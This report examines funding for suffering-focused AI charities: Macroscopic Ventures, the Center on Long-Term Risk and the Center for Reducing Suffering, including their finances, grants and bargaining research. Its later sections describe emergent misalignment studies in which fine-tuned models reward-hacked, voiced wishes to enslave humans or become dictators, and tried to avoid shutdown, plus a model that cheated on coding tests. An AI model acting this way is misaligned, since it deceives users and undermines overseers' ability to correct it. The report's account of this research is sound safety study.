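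At least one person in the same circles decided against investing in Anthropic. In the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a commenter says they declined mainly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans or taking part in something that might increase existential risk. They also worried about becoming biased in the company's favour, both in what they thought and in what they said.

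Donors who focus on extinction, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, have the same conflict of interest because they also fund AI safety. But a funder worried about AI conflict had another reason to hesitate, because the Series A helped a new developer compete with existing ones and so could increase the number of rival AI systems. CLR's staff may have thought a safety-minded developer would improve matters overall, or they may have cared mostly about the financial return.

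Donnelly's lawyer answered questions about the FTX money, but Macroscopic does not seem to have replied publicly to this concern. Its Idealist profile mentions that it makes investments but does not name Anthropic or explain how it manages the conflict of interest. The EA Forum lists the two rounds as "past investments", which does not make clear whether Macroscopic still owns the shares. If Macroscopic published the size of its stake and any sales, outsiders could at least judge how much its grant decisions could affect its own wealth.

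### The same people at the funder and the grantee

OnlineInfo.ch's copy of the register, printed in June 2026, lists four board members of Macroscopic. All four had previously worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) or served on its board, as CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* and its review of 2021 show.

| Person | Role at Macroscopic | Role at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | Co-founder and president of the board | Chair of the board in 2021 |
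| David Althaus | Vice-president of the board | Board member until December 2021 |
| Jonas Vollmer | Board member and manager | Director until June 2020; joined the board in December 2021 |
| Daniel Kestenholz | Board member, possibly a former one | Part-time operations analyst until 2020 |

The register data repeat some names with different addresses, and one of Kestenholz's entries marks him as resigned, so the list may be partly out of date.

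The funder gave money to CLR and received advice from it. CLR's staff began advising the funder in 2019 and by 2021 were recommending grants for it to make. Three of them also formed the team that set up the Cooperative AI Foundation with the funder's money. CLR said it might have serious difficulty maintaining its operations without the funder's support. Donnelly, a co-founder of the funder, chaired CLR's board.

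Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with fewer than 50 people, and those who have spent years on s-risks may judge a proposal better than a stranger could. But there is a risk that nobody outside the circle checks its assumptions, and CLR's own review suggests that this was a real problem. CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its grant recommendations, but admitted it had made no progress on investigating causes systematically and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network. It also had no systematic evaluation of its own research, especially by outside experts, although it had planned to introduce one that year.

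The overlap between the two boards later shrank. By November 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had five trustees, and Vollmer was the only one who also appeared on Macroscopic's board in the register. He could still influence both Macroscopic's grants to the center and how the center spent them, but Donnelly no longer chaired the charity while helping to fund it.

### How far it is an s-risk funder

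Macroscopic's public descriptions do not use the term "s-risk". In December 2023, the EA Forum page *Polaris Ventures* gave Macroscopic's aim as improving the quality of life of future generations, and listed academic subjects it supported, such as game theory and population ethics. The student newspaper Washington Square News (2024) quoted the funder's aim of building "compassion for all sentient beings". The EA Forum's 2026 description refers to "existential risks from conflict", though that phrase may not be Macroscopic's own, because Forum users write and edit such pages.

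A funder that had started from the usual worries about extinction would be unlikely to choose Macroscopic's combination of causes. Conflict and malevolence are two of the three routes to s-risks, and research on AI welfare can help prevent the third, accidents. Macroscopic's list of focus areas on Idealist doesn't include alignment.

In 2020, Althaus and Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering wrote an essay on the long-term risks from malevolent people. CLR credited the essay with creating a new cause area for itself and others. Macroscopic, where Althaus is vice-president, now funds work on the problem.

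The missing term is only weak evidence that Macroscopic has lost interest in s-risks. Vollmer co-wrote the 2019 guidelines on discussing s-risks, and a funder that followed them would describe itself much as Macroscopic does. Its leaders' views could also have broadened since 2019, which would be consistent with its support for AI law and policy.

Macroscopic therefore has s-risk roots, and its founders probably chose its main causes with s-risks in mind, but its grants aren't necessarily all s-risk spending. Its support for CLR clearly is, but a donor who cared only about extinction could also have funded the Institute for Law and AI. Without a breakdown of the $30 million Macroscopic gave in 2025, it is unclear whether only its support for a few specialist groups went to reducing s-risks, nearly the whole amount did, or something in between.

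## The Center on Long-Term Risk and other s-risk groups

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the largest of the few charities that work mainly on s-risks. It employs researchers in London, trains newcomers to the field and makes small grants to outsiders through the CLR Fund. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a much smaller charity, covers a wider range of s-risks and also writes about the ethics of suffering.

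### Income and unnamed donors

CLR was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation until the end of 2021, when it moved to a new British charity that publishes audited accounts. The charity registered in July 2021, so the 2022 figures in its Charity Commission register entry, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, cover almost eighteen months.

| Period | Income | Spending | Income from related parties |
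|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | £2.73 million (81%) |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | £1.63 million (54%) |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | £0.47 million (20%) |

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received £2.27 million in donations in 2024, of which £2.09 million came from grants, according to its *Annual report and financial statements*. Individuals may have given more than the remainder suggests, because the Effective Altruism Foundation also collected gifts for CLR and passed them on. The foundation began to close down that year and transferred money to CLR as it did so, which may have raised CLR's 2024 income above its usual level.

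Besides Open Philanthropy, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland as institutional donors on its transparency page, again without amounts. The closing notes of the accounts don't show how much each of them gave. In those notes, CLR reports only totals received from related parties (people and organizations with close ties to the charity), without naming them.

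Macroscopic, whose co-founder Ruairi Donnelly chaired CLR's trustees until July 2023, is the most likely source of much of this money. But CLR also records a gift of office equipment from the Effective Altruism Foundation in the same note, so the totals may include the foundation's money.

The fall from 81 percent to 20 percent could mean that CLR now depends much less on Macroscopic, or that CLR stopped counting Macroscopic as a related party after Donnelly left the board. In the second case, Macroscopic's grants would be included in the other £1.8 million that CLR received in 2024.

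CLR's 2025 accounts might make this clearer, but its transparency page, last updated in October 2026, has only a budget for 2025. CLR filed each of its earlier accounts on October 30 or 31.

### An expensive office and a funding shortfall

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s office costs were £974,000 in 2024, which was 41 percent of its spending that year and more than the £857,000 it spent on staff. Rent and maintenance accounted for £602,000. Because it was moving out, CLR also set aside £115,000 to restore the old premises and wrote off the last £257,000 of the improvements it had made to them.

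CLR had spent about £567,000 on those improvements by the end of 2022, and it left the building two years later. At the end of 2024 it had committed to only £57,600 of rent for the following year, compared with £417,000 a year earlier. Its spending of £2.36 million is therefore a poor guide to how much s-risk research it pays for in a normal year. The small deficit for 2024 is also misleading, because writing off the improvements used no cash, and CLR's bank balance rose by £450,000 to £2.52 million.

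The office also helps explain why CLR was short of money at the end of 2022 despite having received £1.65 million more than it had spent. About £570,000 of that surplus had gone into the office and its equipment, according to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022). CLR had about £805,000 in the bank, and three months of running costs came to £430,000, so its cash would have lasted less than six months.

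In its appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) attributed its funding shortfall to "recent events", probably meaning the bankruptcy of FTX, which had hurt its main funder. CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which stretched its money to six months. It hoped to raise at least $750,000, enough to last nine months. With $2.17 million, it could last twelve months and reverse some of the cuts.

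CLR recovered quickly. It took in £1.04 million more than it spent in 2023, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), and by October 2024 it had enough reserves for more than a year. It also spent more in 2023 than in the previous accounting period, so the budget cut seems to have prevented growth more than it shrank the charity. Over half of the year's income came from related parties, so people and organizations already close to CLR funded much of the recovery.

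The appeal included comments from people outside CLR. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that someone was doing CLR's job. He thought it had occasionally made small amounts of progress that he could recognize, but also that it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends". Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, considered CLR's topics the most important ones for reducing future suffering and said he had learnt a lot from its research. CLR chose which comments to print, so they are not a fair sample of outside opinion, but including Soares's criticism suggests that it wasn't looking only for praise.

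### Two changes of leadership

Several managers ran CLR together until August 2023, when Jesse Clifton became executive director. He stepped down in January 2025 and became an adviser. Tristan Cook succeeded him, with the title of managing director, and Mia Taylor served as research director until August 2025. Cook stayed on, and Niels Warncke now leads the experimental research, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

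By then, none of CLR's four senior managers from the start of 2022 was still in senior management. Daniel Kokotajlo had gone to OpenAI in 2022, and Stefan Torges had moved from running operations to the board of trustees. Emery Cooper had left senior management in 2023 but still helped manage the CLR Fund. Such people are hard to replace in a field this small. CLR had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors in 2022 and guessed that five to ten of them might turn out to be really valuable.

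The departures most hurt CLR's work on finding and training newcomers. In 2022, CLR held a retreat for 33 people and ran two introductory courses. In 2023 and 2024, it took ten summer fellows each year, and more than twenty people joined each year's introductory course. Fellows spend two months on a research project with a mentor. By late 2024, staff changes and expiring contracts had reduced this work.

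In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took only four summer fellows, despite a record number of applications. CLR says it chose a small group to ensure good mentoring and keep its hiring standards high, so the departures were not the only reason. It hired one of the four, Daniel Tan. CLR still ran a course and gave career advice, but it put most other community building aside.

In December 2025, CLR asked donors for $400,000 toward its 2026 budget. It wanted to hire up to three experimental researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, and to pay for computing. The coordinator would focus on people with connections to AI companies, because CLR hopes to persuade those companies to adopt its proposals.

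CLR does not appear to have announced how much it raised. But its finances were far more comfortable than in 2022, since it was asking for money to expand and to keep a full year of reserves. A donation in 2026 was therefore likely to help pay for another researcher, if CLR could find a suitable one.

### What the CLR Fund has paid for

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also makes grants to people outside the organization through a fund it previously called the EAF Fund. Its *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants between September 2018 and March 2026, worth about $1.6 million in total. The table converts grants in pounds at $1.25 per pound.

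| Purpose | Number of grants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 25 | $777,000 |
| University study | 12 | $691,000 |
| Teaching buy-outs | 4 | $134,000 |
| Career support | 5 | $30,000 |

In 2019, for instance, the fund gave £66,000 for a teaching buy-out to free Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge, from teaching for a year so he could do research. He planned a book on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it would reveal about the world, not only by what it would cause. CLR cares about this theory because AI systems that reason alike might cooperate without communicating, each taking its own choice as evidence of what the others will do.

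Half of the 46 grants were for less than $20,000 each. The largest by far, $251,060 in October 2021, went to the University of Michigan for a two-year project led by the computer scientist Michael Wellman. He works on empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers have programs with different strategies play against each other many times in simulation. They use the scores to estimate how well each strategy does against the others, and then work out which combinations are stable, meaning that no player would gain by switching strategies.

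Wellman's project was to extend the method and use it to design and test AI systems that bargain. The fund's managers hoped other researchers would use his tools and pay more attention to bargaining problems. The managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was worth the risk.

Most of the fund's other large grants supported individuals' careers. Johannes Treutlein received about $145,000 for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto, although he did not plan to focus mainly on s-risks. Caspar Oesterheld received $100,000 during his doctorate. Timothy Chan received about $85,000 to retrain in computer science, as well as smaller grants for other purposes.

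Some of these grants seem to have succeeded. Kokotajlo received $27,450 in 2018 to double the time he could spend on research, and published his post on commitment races the following year. Anthony DiGiovanni, then a doctoral student in statistics, received about $83,000 so that he would not have to teach an introductory class. He later joined CLR and wrote its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Both men already wanted to work on these problems and might have done so without the money, but the grants probably gave them more time.

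The fund does not make grants to CLR itself, but much of its money has gone to people CLR knew well. Treutlein, Kaj Sotala and Tobias Pulver had all worked for CLR, and together they received about $260,000, or 16 percent of the total. For the grants to Treutlein and Pulver, two of the three fund managers had worked with the applicant. In both cases, the managers acknowledged the conflict of interest and explained why they went ahead. They added that grants within their network were particularly cost-effective because they already knew the applicants.

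That is a reasonable argument for a fund with little staff time, but it also favours people who already agree with CLR. Outsiders now have less to judge the grants by. CLR published several paragraphs of reasons for many of the early grants, including doubts about some of them, but it has described each new recipient since 2022 in a single line.

### Money without enough good uses

In 2019, the fund made six grants worth $221,306 and had about $600,000 left over, partly because the Effective Altruism Foundation had tried and failed to hire an analyst to help with grants. Having plenty of money may have lowered the fund's standards. It gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative that year, although its managers did not think research on wild animals contributed to their main priorities. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they made the grant partly because the fund had so much money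 available.

The fund gave away much more in the next few years, but has since almost stopped. From January 2025 to March 2026, it listed only three grants:

- $1,300 for research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to behave badly in general
- $5,000 for research on the conditions that certain harmful scenarios require
- £1,200 for research on how advanced AI systems might influence each other without communicating

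These grants total less than $10,000, yet the fund had £127,507 at the end of 2024. Donors gave that money for grants, so CLR can't simply spend it on its own staff. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. CLR's change of leadership doesn't obviously explain it either, because the same three people have managed the fund since 2023. They may have received fewer good applications or had less time to look for them, but CLR has not explained the decline.

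The numbers for earlier years are less certain because the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reports different figures in its grant list and its accounts. For 2024, the list has ten grants, nine paid by CLR and one by the Effective Altruism Foundation. The accounts have only seven, three from CLR worth £128,874 and four from the foundation worth £9,724. The totals are much closer, at about £134,000 on the list and £138,598 in the accounts. CLR may have grouped payments differently or recorded some of them in a different year.

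The 2023 figures show a similar mismatch, with five grants on the list and seven in the accounts. Neither discrepancy changes the overall picture, but counting grants to measure the fund's activity could give quite different results depending on the source.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which is much smaller than CLR. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its usual budget at about $125,000 a year. CLR spent about six times that on rent and maintenance in 2024.

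CRS recently grew from three people to seven and expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. When a reader of its appeal asked how it could employ seven people so cheaply, one of the founders explained that many worked part-time, so the team amounted to about five full-time staff. The founder also did not need a regular salary, and the others received moderate pay.

In 2022 the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) received £171,067 in donations and spent £101,866, almost all of it on salaries (£98,277). All of its donors were individuals, as they still were at the end of 2025. By then, CRS was also looking for outside funding. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked for $200,000 and said that half of this would be enough to keep its key staff.

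Relying on individual donors protects CRS from the loss of a single large funder, which was CLR's problem in 2022. But it keeps the charity small, and staff who accept low pay are in effect donating part of their salaries. Low pay may be hard to sustain if CRS keeps growing or wants to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company.

CLR and CRS both aim to prevent s-risks but differ on how to do it. CLR concentrates on conflict between AI systems and wants to give developers specific technical advice. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) lists conflict as one of several dangers, along with the mistreatment of artificial beings and the spread of factory farming or wild animal suffering into space.

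CRS's stated mission is both to develop ethical views that give priority to suffering and to research how best to reduce it, according to Charity Navigator's *Center for Reducing Suffering*. It mostly produces books and essays, such as Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, an introduction to s-risks, and Vinding's *Reasoned Politics*. It also runs an introductory fellowship and publishes a weekly newsletter.

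The main argument for working on values is that nobody knows which s-risk is most likely. Advice on how AI systems should bargain does nothing for animals on other planets, whereas people who care more about suffering might act against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. CLR's approach depends on more specific assumptions, for example that conflict between AI systems is a major source of s-risks and that developers will take its advice.

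But changing values is slow, and its effects are hard to measure. A book that persuades a few thousand readers may make no difference if a handful of companies and governments decide how to use advanced AI within a few years. CLR's narrower approach has an advantage if AI develops quickly, because it could change the systems directly. Donors who expect slower progress, or who doubt that anyone can design useful safeguards in advance, have more reason to prefer CRS.

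CRS also defends moral views that writers following the 2019 guidelines would treat with great caution. Simon Knutsson left CLR's predecessor over those guidelines. In his first essay for CRS, published in 2023, he argued that reducing suffering matters and that nothing has positive value.

CRS and CLR are closely connected, despite Knutsson's move. Baumann is a trustee of CLR and one of the three managers of its fund. However, CRS does not appear among the fund's 46 grants, and its budget is very small compared with CLR's.

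### A small donor that wants publicity

Both charities are fairly careful about how they present s-risks to the public. At least one small donor has been less cautious. In 2025, a call for applications on the EA Forum offered grants to people who would raise awareness of extinction risks or s-risks from AI, or campaign for a pause in AI development. The donor wanted videos, social media campaigns and frequent protests, and preferred applicants who already had a large audience and worked fast.

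One reader objected that publicizing s-risks could make them more likely, for instance by giving malicious people ideas. Another replied that people can hardly prevent a danger they haven't heard of, and that cruelty and torture are already familiar from history and fiction. Publicity about the general problem probably adds little to what a malicious person already knows. Detailed descriptions of how to threaten someone with mass suffering would be more dangerous. A donor who rewards speed and reach gives applicants little reason to consider the difference between the two.

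## Research paid for by s-risk donors: bargaining and malicious AI personas

CLR's researchers began with theory about why advanced AI systems might fight each other and how to make such fights less harmful. By 2025 they had moved much of their effort to experiments on language models that turn malicious during training. AI companies quickly took up the experiments but don't seem to have acted on the bargaining research, which depended far more on money from s-risk donors.

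### The 2020 research agenda

Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out the theoretical programme. Its goal was to prevent "cooperation failures" between parties that have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Cooperation failures cover wars, coercion and situations where everyone acts selfishly and ends up worse off. Clifton expected AI to change how well the parties can commit to promises and threats, alter themselves or build successors, and predict one another. These failures could also happen between people who merely use powerful AI tools, so the agenda did not depend on AI systems having goals of their own.

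One example in it comes from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory they can't divide. Suppose it is worth 100 to each, each side would lose 20 from the fighting itself, and the first country has a 60 percent chance of winning. On average, war is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. The odds stay the same but neither side suffers the losses from fighting, so the averages rise to 60 and 40. The countries still have to agree on the odds and honour the result, which is why Clifton thought private information and weak commitments were more plausible causes of war than indivisible prizes.

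The agenda also discussed Kokotajlo's commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. Clifton noted that transparency could help, because a country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before building its own. It could also hurt, because a driver in a game of Chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

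A common objection to this worry is that people rarely carry out terrible threats today. Kokotajlo replied in *The Commitment Races problem* that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, which would make threats less risky for them.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a reason to doubt another objection, that any system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee a damaging clash and avoid it. Even extremely capable agents may start from different assumptions, or take different shortcuts when they can't compute everything, and so make incompatible demands. Two agents can be intelligent enough to see that a clash would be damaging and still not know which of them should back down.

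### A threat with and without a surrogate goal

Bargaining will sometimes fail, and the main proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is meant to make those failures harmless. Caspar Oesterheld thought of it in 2016 while working at CLR, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal".

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent run his business. Alice threatens to pay for negative advertisements about Bob unless the agent withdraws from a local market. Bob therefore gives his agent an extra goal: it should mind Alice burning her own money as much as it minds her spending the same sum on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn money instead.

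The payoffs below are invented, in thousands of dollars.

| What happens | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The agent gives in | −60 | +60 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −200 | −20 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns the money | 0 | −20 |

Suppose the agent gives in 70 percent of the time and refuses the other 30 percent because it wrongly thinks Alice is bluffing. Without the surrogate goal, Bob loses 102 on average, 42 from giving in and 60 from the advertisements, and Alice gains 36.

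With the surrogate goal, the agent treats the burning of 20 as if it cost Bob 200, so it gives in exactly as often as before. Alice still gains 36 on average, but Bob now loses only 42. The whole improvement comes from the cases where bargaining fails. Baumann acknowledges in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that Bob can still lose his market to extortion. But for someone worried about s-risks, the failures matter most, since the threat might be to create enormous numbers of suffering minds.

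The change must not leave Alice worse off, because she chooses which threat to make. If the agent gave in to money-burning threats only half the time, they would earn her an average of 20, so she would go back to threatening advertisements, which earn her 36, and Bob would gain nothing. Baumann adds that a threatener who would lose out might punish people for adopting surrogate goals, and would aim the punishment at something they really care about.

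Alice currently has no reason to prefer either threat. Bob can give her a reason to prefer the harmless one by making his agent object to the burning of 19 as much as to the spending of 20. Alice's average gain from the harmless threat then rises to 36.3. A much larger concession would be a mistake because it would make extortion more profitable and encourage more of it.

The surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. Baumann's example was preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres almost never exist, so an agent with this goal would rarely waste effort on it.

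Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI alignment field, independently came up with a similar idea but thought it would fail because an agent that really cared about platinum spheres would have a reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal, or to delete the first. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to never changing its goals again, though he was unsure how to build such a commitment.

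### The formal definition

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalized the idea. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission, backed by an army, to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. If both commissions demand it, the countries go to war.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes that both countries forbid their commissions from raising an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. One way to get the commissions to do so is to tie their pay to the payoffs of the original game.

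| | Both demand | One demands, one yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, with armies | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| New game, as the commissions score it | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| New game, real payoffs to the countries | 1 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Where they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless quarrel. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one, because otherwise an unarmed country would be easy to invade.

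In the formal definition, Γ is the original game and Γˢ is the new one, which may have fewer options and different scores. Π(Γ) is whatever outcome the representatives reach when they play Γ, and u gives the real payoffs to the people they represent. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The inequality must hold for every player, and the improvement is strict if there is also some chance that at least one player does better. Certainty matters because the countries then don't have to estimate how often their commissions would go to war. They would need that estimate to know whether an ordinary compromise was better on average, but here the new outcome is at least as good whatever the commissions do.

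The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. The second assumption is natural for a machine that responds only to its scores, but less so for a negotiator who knows that the war isn't real and may feel free to take more risks.

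### When agents would agree to the change

An agent may still refuse a safe Pareto improvement if it fears that accepting will make its opponent bolder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when that fear is justified. It drops the assumption that players can't estimate what will happen. Each player now has beliefs about the other and submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting.

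In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Each side may insist on its favourite because it expects the other to yield.

The researchers add a step called renegotiation:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
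2. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes something that is better for at least one side and worse for neither.
3. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

They prove that a player never expects to lose by adding this step to its program, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. But the two sides could propose different improvements, which would recreate the original conflict. So in a second version, each program offers a set of acceptable outcomes and can adjust the set after reading the other program.

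The main theorem concerns a fallback called the Pareto meet minimum. It gives each player its lowest payoff among the outcomes that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the meeting example, each player gets 1, the same as it would get by letting the other have its favourite slot. Under similar assumptions about punishment, players always have reason to include this fallback in their offers. If both do, neither ends up worse off than if it had given in. Offering the fallback is fairly safe because an aggressive opponent gets no more from it than it could have had by conceding.

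Even with this guarantee, the players may fail to find anything better than the fallback. The proof also assumes that they can read each other's code exactly and submit their programs at the same time, and real AI systems might do neither. Still, the result addresses a serious objection by showing that agents can have selfish reasons to accept these arrangements without first agreeing on what is fair.

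### Credibility, cheating and backfire

Bob's surrogate goal works only if Alice believes in it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that people usually infer what others value from what they do. An agent that never acts to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them, but acting to prevent them wastes its owner's resources. He hopes advanced AI systems could avoid this dilemma by letting others inspect their goals directly. Other researchers are looking for weaker requirements. For example, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify only afterwards.

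Alice may also know things that Bob doesn't. If burning money would embarrass her in front of her investors, she will prefer the advertisements. Bob can compensate by making the harmless threat more attractive, but he then has to give up some bargaining power.

Cheating is harder to deal with. Once Bob knows that a refusal can't hurt him, he may be tempted to make his agent more stubborn. Alice will expect this and ignore the surrogate goal. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers two rules that might reassure her. The first requires an agent to demand the same share whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. The second also requires it to demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse to take part. An agent that always demands 60 percent, but would have demanded 50 if it had known the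 other side wouldn't take part, follows the first rule but breaks the second.

It is still unclear which rule is necessary, and the answer affects when developers would have to act. If agents need the second rule, they probably have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining decisions. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has more reason not to inflate its demands than an agent that sets its demands first. The CLR Fund gave £2,000 in 2024 for research on the cheating problem.

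Attempts to help could also backfire. A developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. Campaigning for safe Pareto improvements also carries risks. For instance, training AI systems to avoid hasty commitments might make them delay commitments that would prevent a disaster.

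DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. He argues for working on them now because someone might rule them out by mistake and the stakes are very high. This makes the value of the research hard to judge. If capable systems will work out the answer themselves, CLR's research protects against a fairly unlikely mistake, and it must avoid causing a different one.

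### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and his co-authors ran what they believe were the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. They tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now far behind the best systems.

Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked badly. Two other methods worked much better. One was to fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own responses to the ordinary threats. The other split the task into three requests. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat, then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Surrogate goals don't appear in the last request, so the model has no chance to reason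 that the threat is harmless and refuse.

Oesterheld and colleagues also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire. Neither method should change a model's choices in these scenarios, but the three-step method changed them by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. The three-step method failed on GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

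The experiments show that the target's half of the arrangement is feasible in simple cases where the target can only give in or refuse. They don't test the other half, because no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal and nobody could profit by cheating.

### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

CLR's best-known experiments concern emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow task a model was trained on, and have little to do with bargaining. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions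 without the extra training. The effect disappeared when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the model had learned from the apparent intent and not just from the bad code.

Other researchers have found the same effect in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. The effect varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question beforehand. The training may therefore bring out tendencies that the model already had.

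The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the original study and to a follow-up on reward hacking, which means exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing what the person wanted. The follow-up trained GPT-4.1 on harmless tricks for small tasks, such as writing a poem to please a flawed grader. The model began to write fantasies about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. This matters because developers rarely set out to train a model to write insecure code, but models often accidentally learn to exploit scoring.

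CLR then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, and remove it when they use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training does less to change the model's general character. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included a statement that the model always spoke Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the statement was removed.

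Anthropic tested the remedy under more realistic conditions, on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned as a result. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, though the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time.

Some apparent successes may also be misleading, because a model can learn to misbehave only when the training instruction is present and so look safe in any test that omits it. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that its researchers raised this problem in early 2026 and later proposed a modified technique.

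### Why malice matters more than indifference

CLR studies these models because it regards malicious personas as an especially worrying kind of alignment failure. A persona is a consistent character that a model can take on. A model with a cruel persona might aim to cause suffering for its own sake, whereas other systems might be indifferent to suffering. It might also carry out a threat that a merely selfish system would have no reason to carry out. In 2026 CLR decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

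The experiments give this fear only limited support. Researchers were surprised to find that ordinary training can produce a model that talks like a villain, but a few cruel answers are much weaker evidence that a powerful system would keep a cruel goal for years and act on it consistently. Preventing malicious personas would still be useful apart from s-risks, because it would help keep chatbots from encouraging murder.

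CLR has also investigated whether training models by trial and error on constant-sum games makes them spiteful, meaning willing to accept a loss to hurt someone else. In these games, such as two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. A player that wants to win therefore behaves identically to one that wants its opponent to lose, so training rewards both equally.

Selfish and spiteful models behave differently only in games that are not constant-sum. Suppose a model can choose between 5 points for each player, or 4 for itself and 0 for its opponent. A selfish model takes the first option and a spiteful one takes the second. If training on constant-sum games made models choose the second option more often, developers would have reason to be careful about training systems to beat each other.

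The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on advanced technology, helped pay for the work. CLR had not published it by December 2025, and its list of publications for the first half of 2026 includes nothing on spite. It is therefore unknown whether constant-sum training has this effect.

### What reached the AI companies

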